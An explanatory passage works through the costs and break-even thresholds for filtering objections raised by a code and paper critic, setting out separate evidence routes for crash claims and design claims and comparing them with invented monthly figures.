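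The harm from a false alarm depends on where the critic sends the objection. Suppose an undetected error wastes 40 hours of other researchers' time, and the paper's authors need one hour to check an objection. If the critic asks the authors privately and a false alarm does no further harm, the objection is worth raising when its probability of being correct is above 1/40, or 2.5%. If the critic publishes the objection, and a false accusation does the authors another 100 hours' worth of harm through replies and lost reputation, the threshold is (1 + 100) / (40 + 100), or about 72%.

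An objection can therefore be worth a private question but not a public comment. The 2.5% figure is too optimistic in practice, because authors who get 40 questions for every real error will soon stop answering. A second-stage reviewer should therefore read the objections before anyone sends them.

Measuring such a filter is difficult too. Authors know their data best but have a reason to deny mistakes, so an admission is strong evidence that an objection was true, while a denial is weaker evidence that it was false. An outside expert should look at the disputed cases. These judgments don't measure recall, which would require planting errors or using papers with published corrections.

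### A reviewer for crashes and design faults

Suppose a team's critic reviews a large C program and raises 200 objections a month. Half of them predict a crash and half criticise the design. The team sets up two routes:

1. **Sorting.** A program or a model sorts the objections by what would go wrong. Any objection that predicts a crash in the present code takes the crash route, even if the critic called it a design fault. Otherwise the critic could avoid the evidence rule by changing the label. An objection that makes both kinds of claim becomes two objections.
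2. **Crash route.** The critic has to submit a crashing input, which the team runs many times with several sanitizers. Proved objections go straight to a developer. The second-stage reviewer reads the rest, and they stay in a weekly queue unless it can refute them.
3. **Design route.** The critic has to cite the lines involved and describe a likely change that would go wrong. The second-stage reviewer then judges whether the fault matters. If it can't decide, the team drops the objection.

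The default depends on how long objections take to check and how much time the correct ones save. In this invented example, catching a crash saves 600 minutes. Checking an objection takes 5 minutes if it comes with a crashing input and 60 if it doesn't, and a false alarm wastes another 30. Catching a design fault saves only 120 minutes. Checking it takes 15 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 15.

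| Objection | True | False | Chance of being true | Break-even | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash, with a crashing input | 16 | 2 | 89% | 5.6% | Report at once |
| Crash, unproved and not refuted | 3 | 12 | 20% | 14.3% | Weekly queue |
| Crash, refuted by the reviewer | 1 | 66 | 1.5% | 14.3% | Drop |
| Design, approved by the reviewer | 24 | 21 | 53% | 22.2% | Report |
| Design, rejected or undecided | 6 | 49 | 11% | 22.2% | Drop |

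The team logs the dropped objections and checks a sample of them from each route.

The next table compares this arrangement with using a single rule for everything. The figure for the reviewer alone assumes that no objection comes with a crashing input, and that the reviewer passes the same shares of true and false crash objections as it did among the unproved ones. The figures exclude the cost of running the filters.

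| Rule | Time saved per month |
|---|---|
| Separate routes | 198 hours |
| Crashing input required for everything | 158 hours |
| Reviewer alone for everything | 148 hours |
| No filter | 78 hours |

Requiring a crashing input for every objection loses about 40 hours compared with separate routes. About 32 of those hours come from the design faults, which can never meet the requirement. The other 9 come from the weekly queue of unproved crashes, whose value depends on how quickly developers can check an objection. If each check took 100 minutes instead of 60, the break-even would rise to 20.6%, and the queue would no longer be worth reading.
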